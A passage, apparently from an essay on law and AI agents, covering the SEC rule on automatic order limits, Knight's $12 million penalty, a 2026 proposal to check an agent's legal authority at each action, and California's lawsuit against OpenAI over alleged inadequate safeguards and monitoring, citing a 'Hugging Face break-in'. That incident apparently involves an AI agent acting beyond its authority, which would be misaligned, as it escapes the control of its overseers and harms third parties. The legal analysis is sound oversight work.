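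Financial law is more specific about automatic limits. An SEC rule requires brokers to block orders that exceed preset financial limits before those orders reach the market. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, but it did not ensure that the firm's limits worked. Knight paid a $12 million penalty to settle charges that it had broken the rule.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose that computers should check an agent's legal authority at the moment of each action, because courts can only respond later. They list testing the design in practice as an open question. They note that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over incidents including the Hugging Face break-in. The state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, so a court may have to decide how much monitoring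 is enough.
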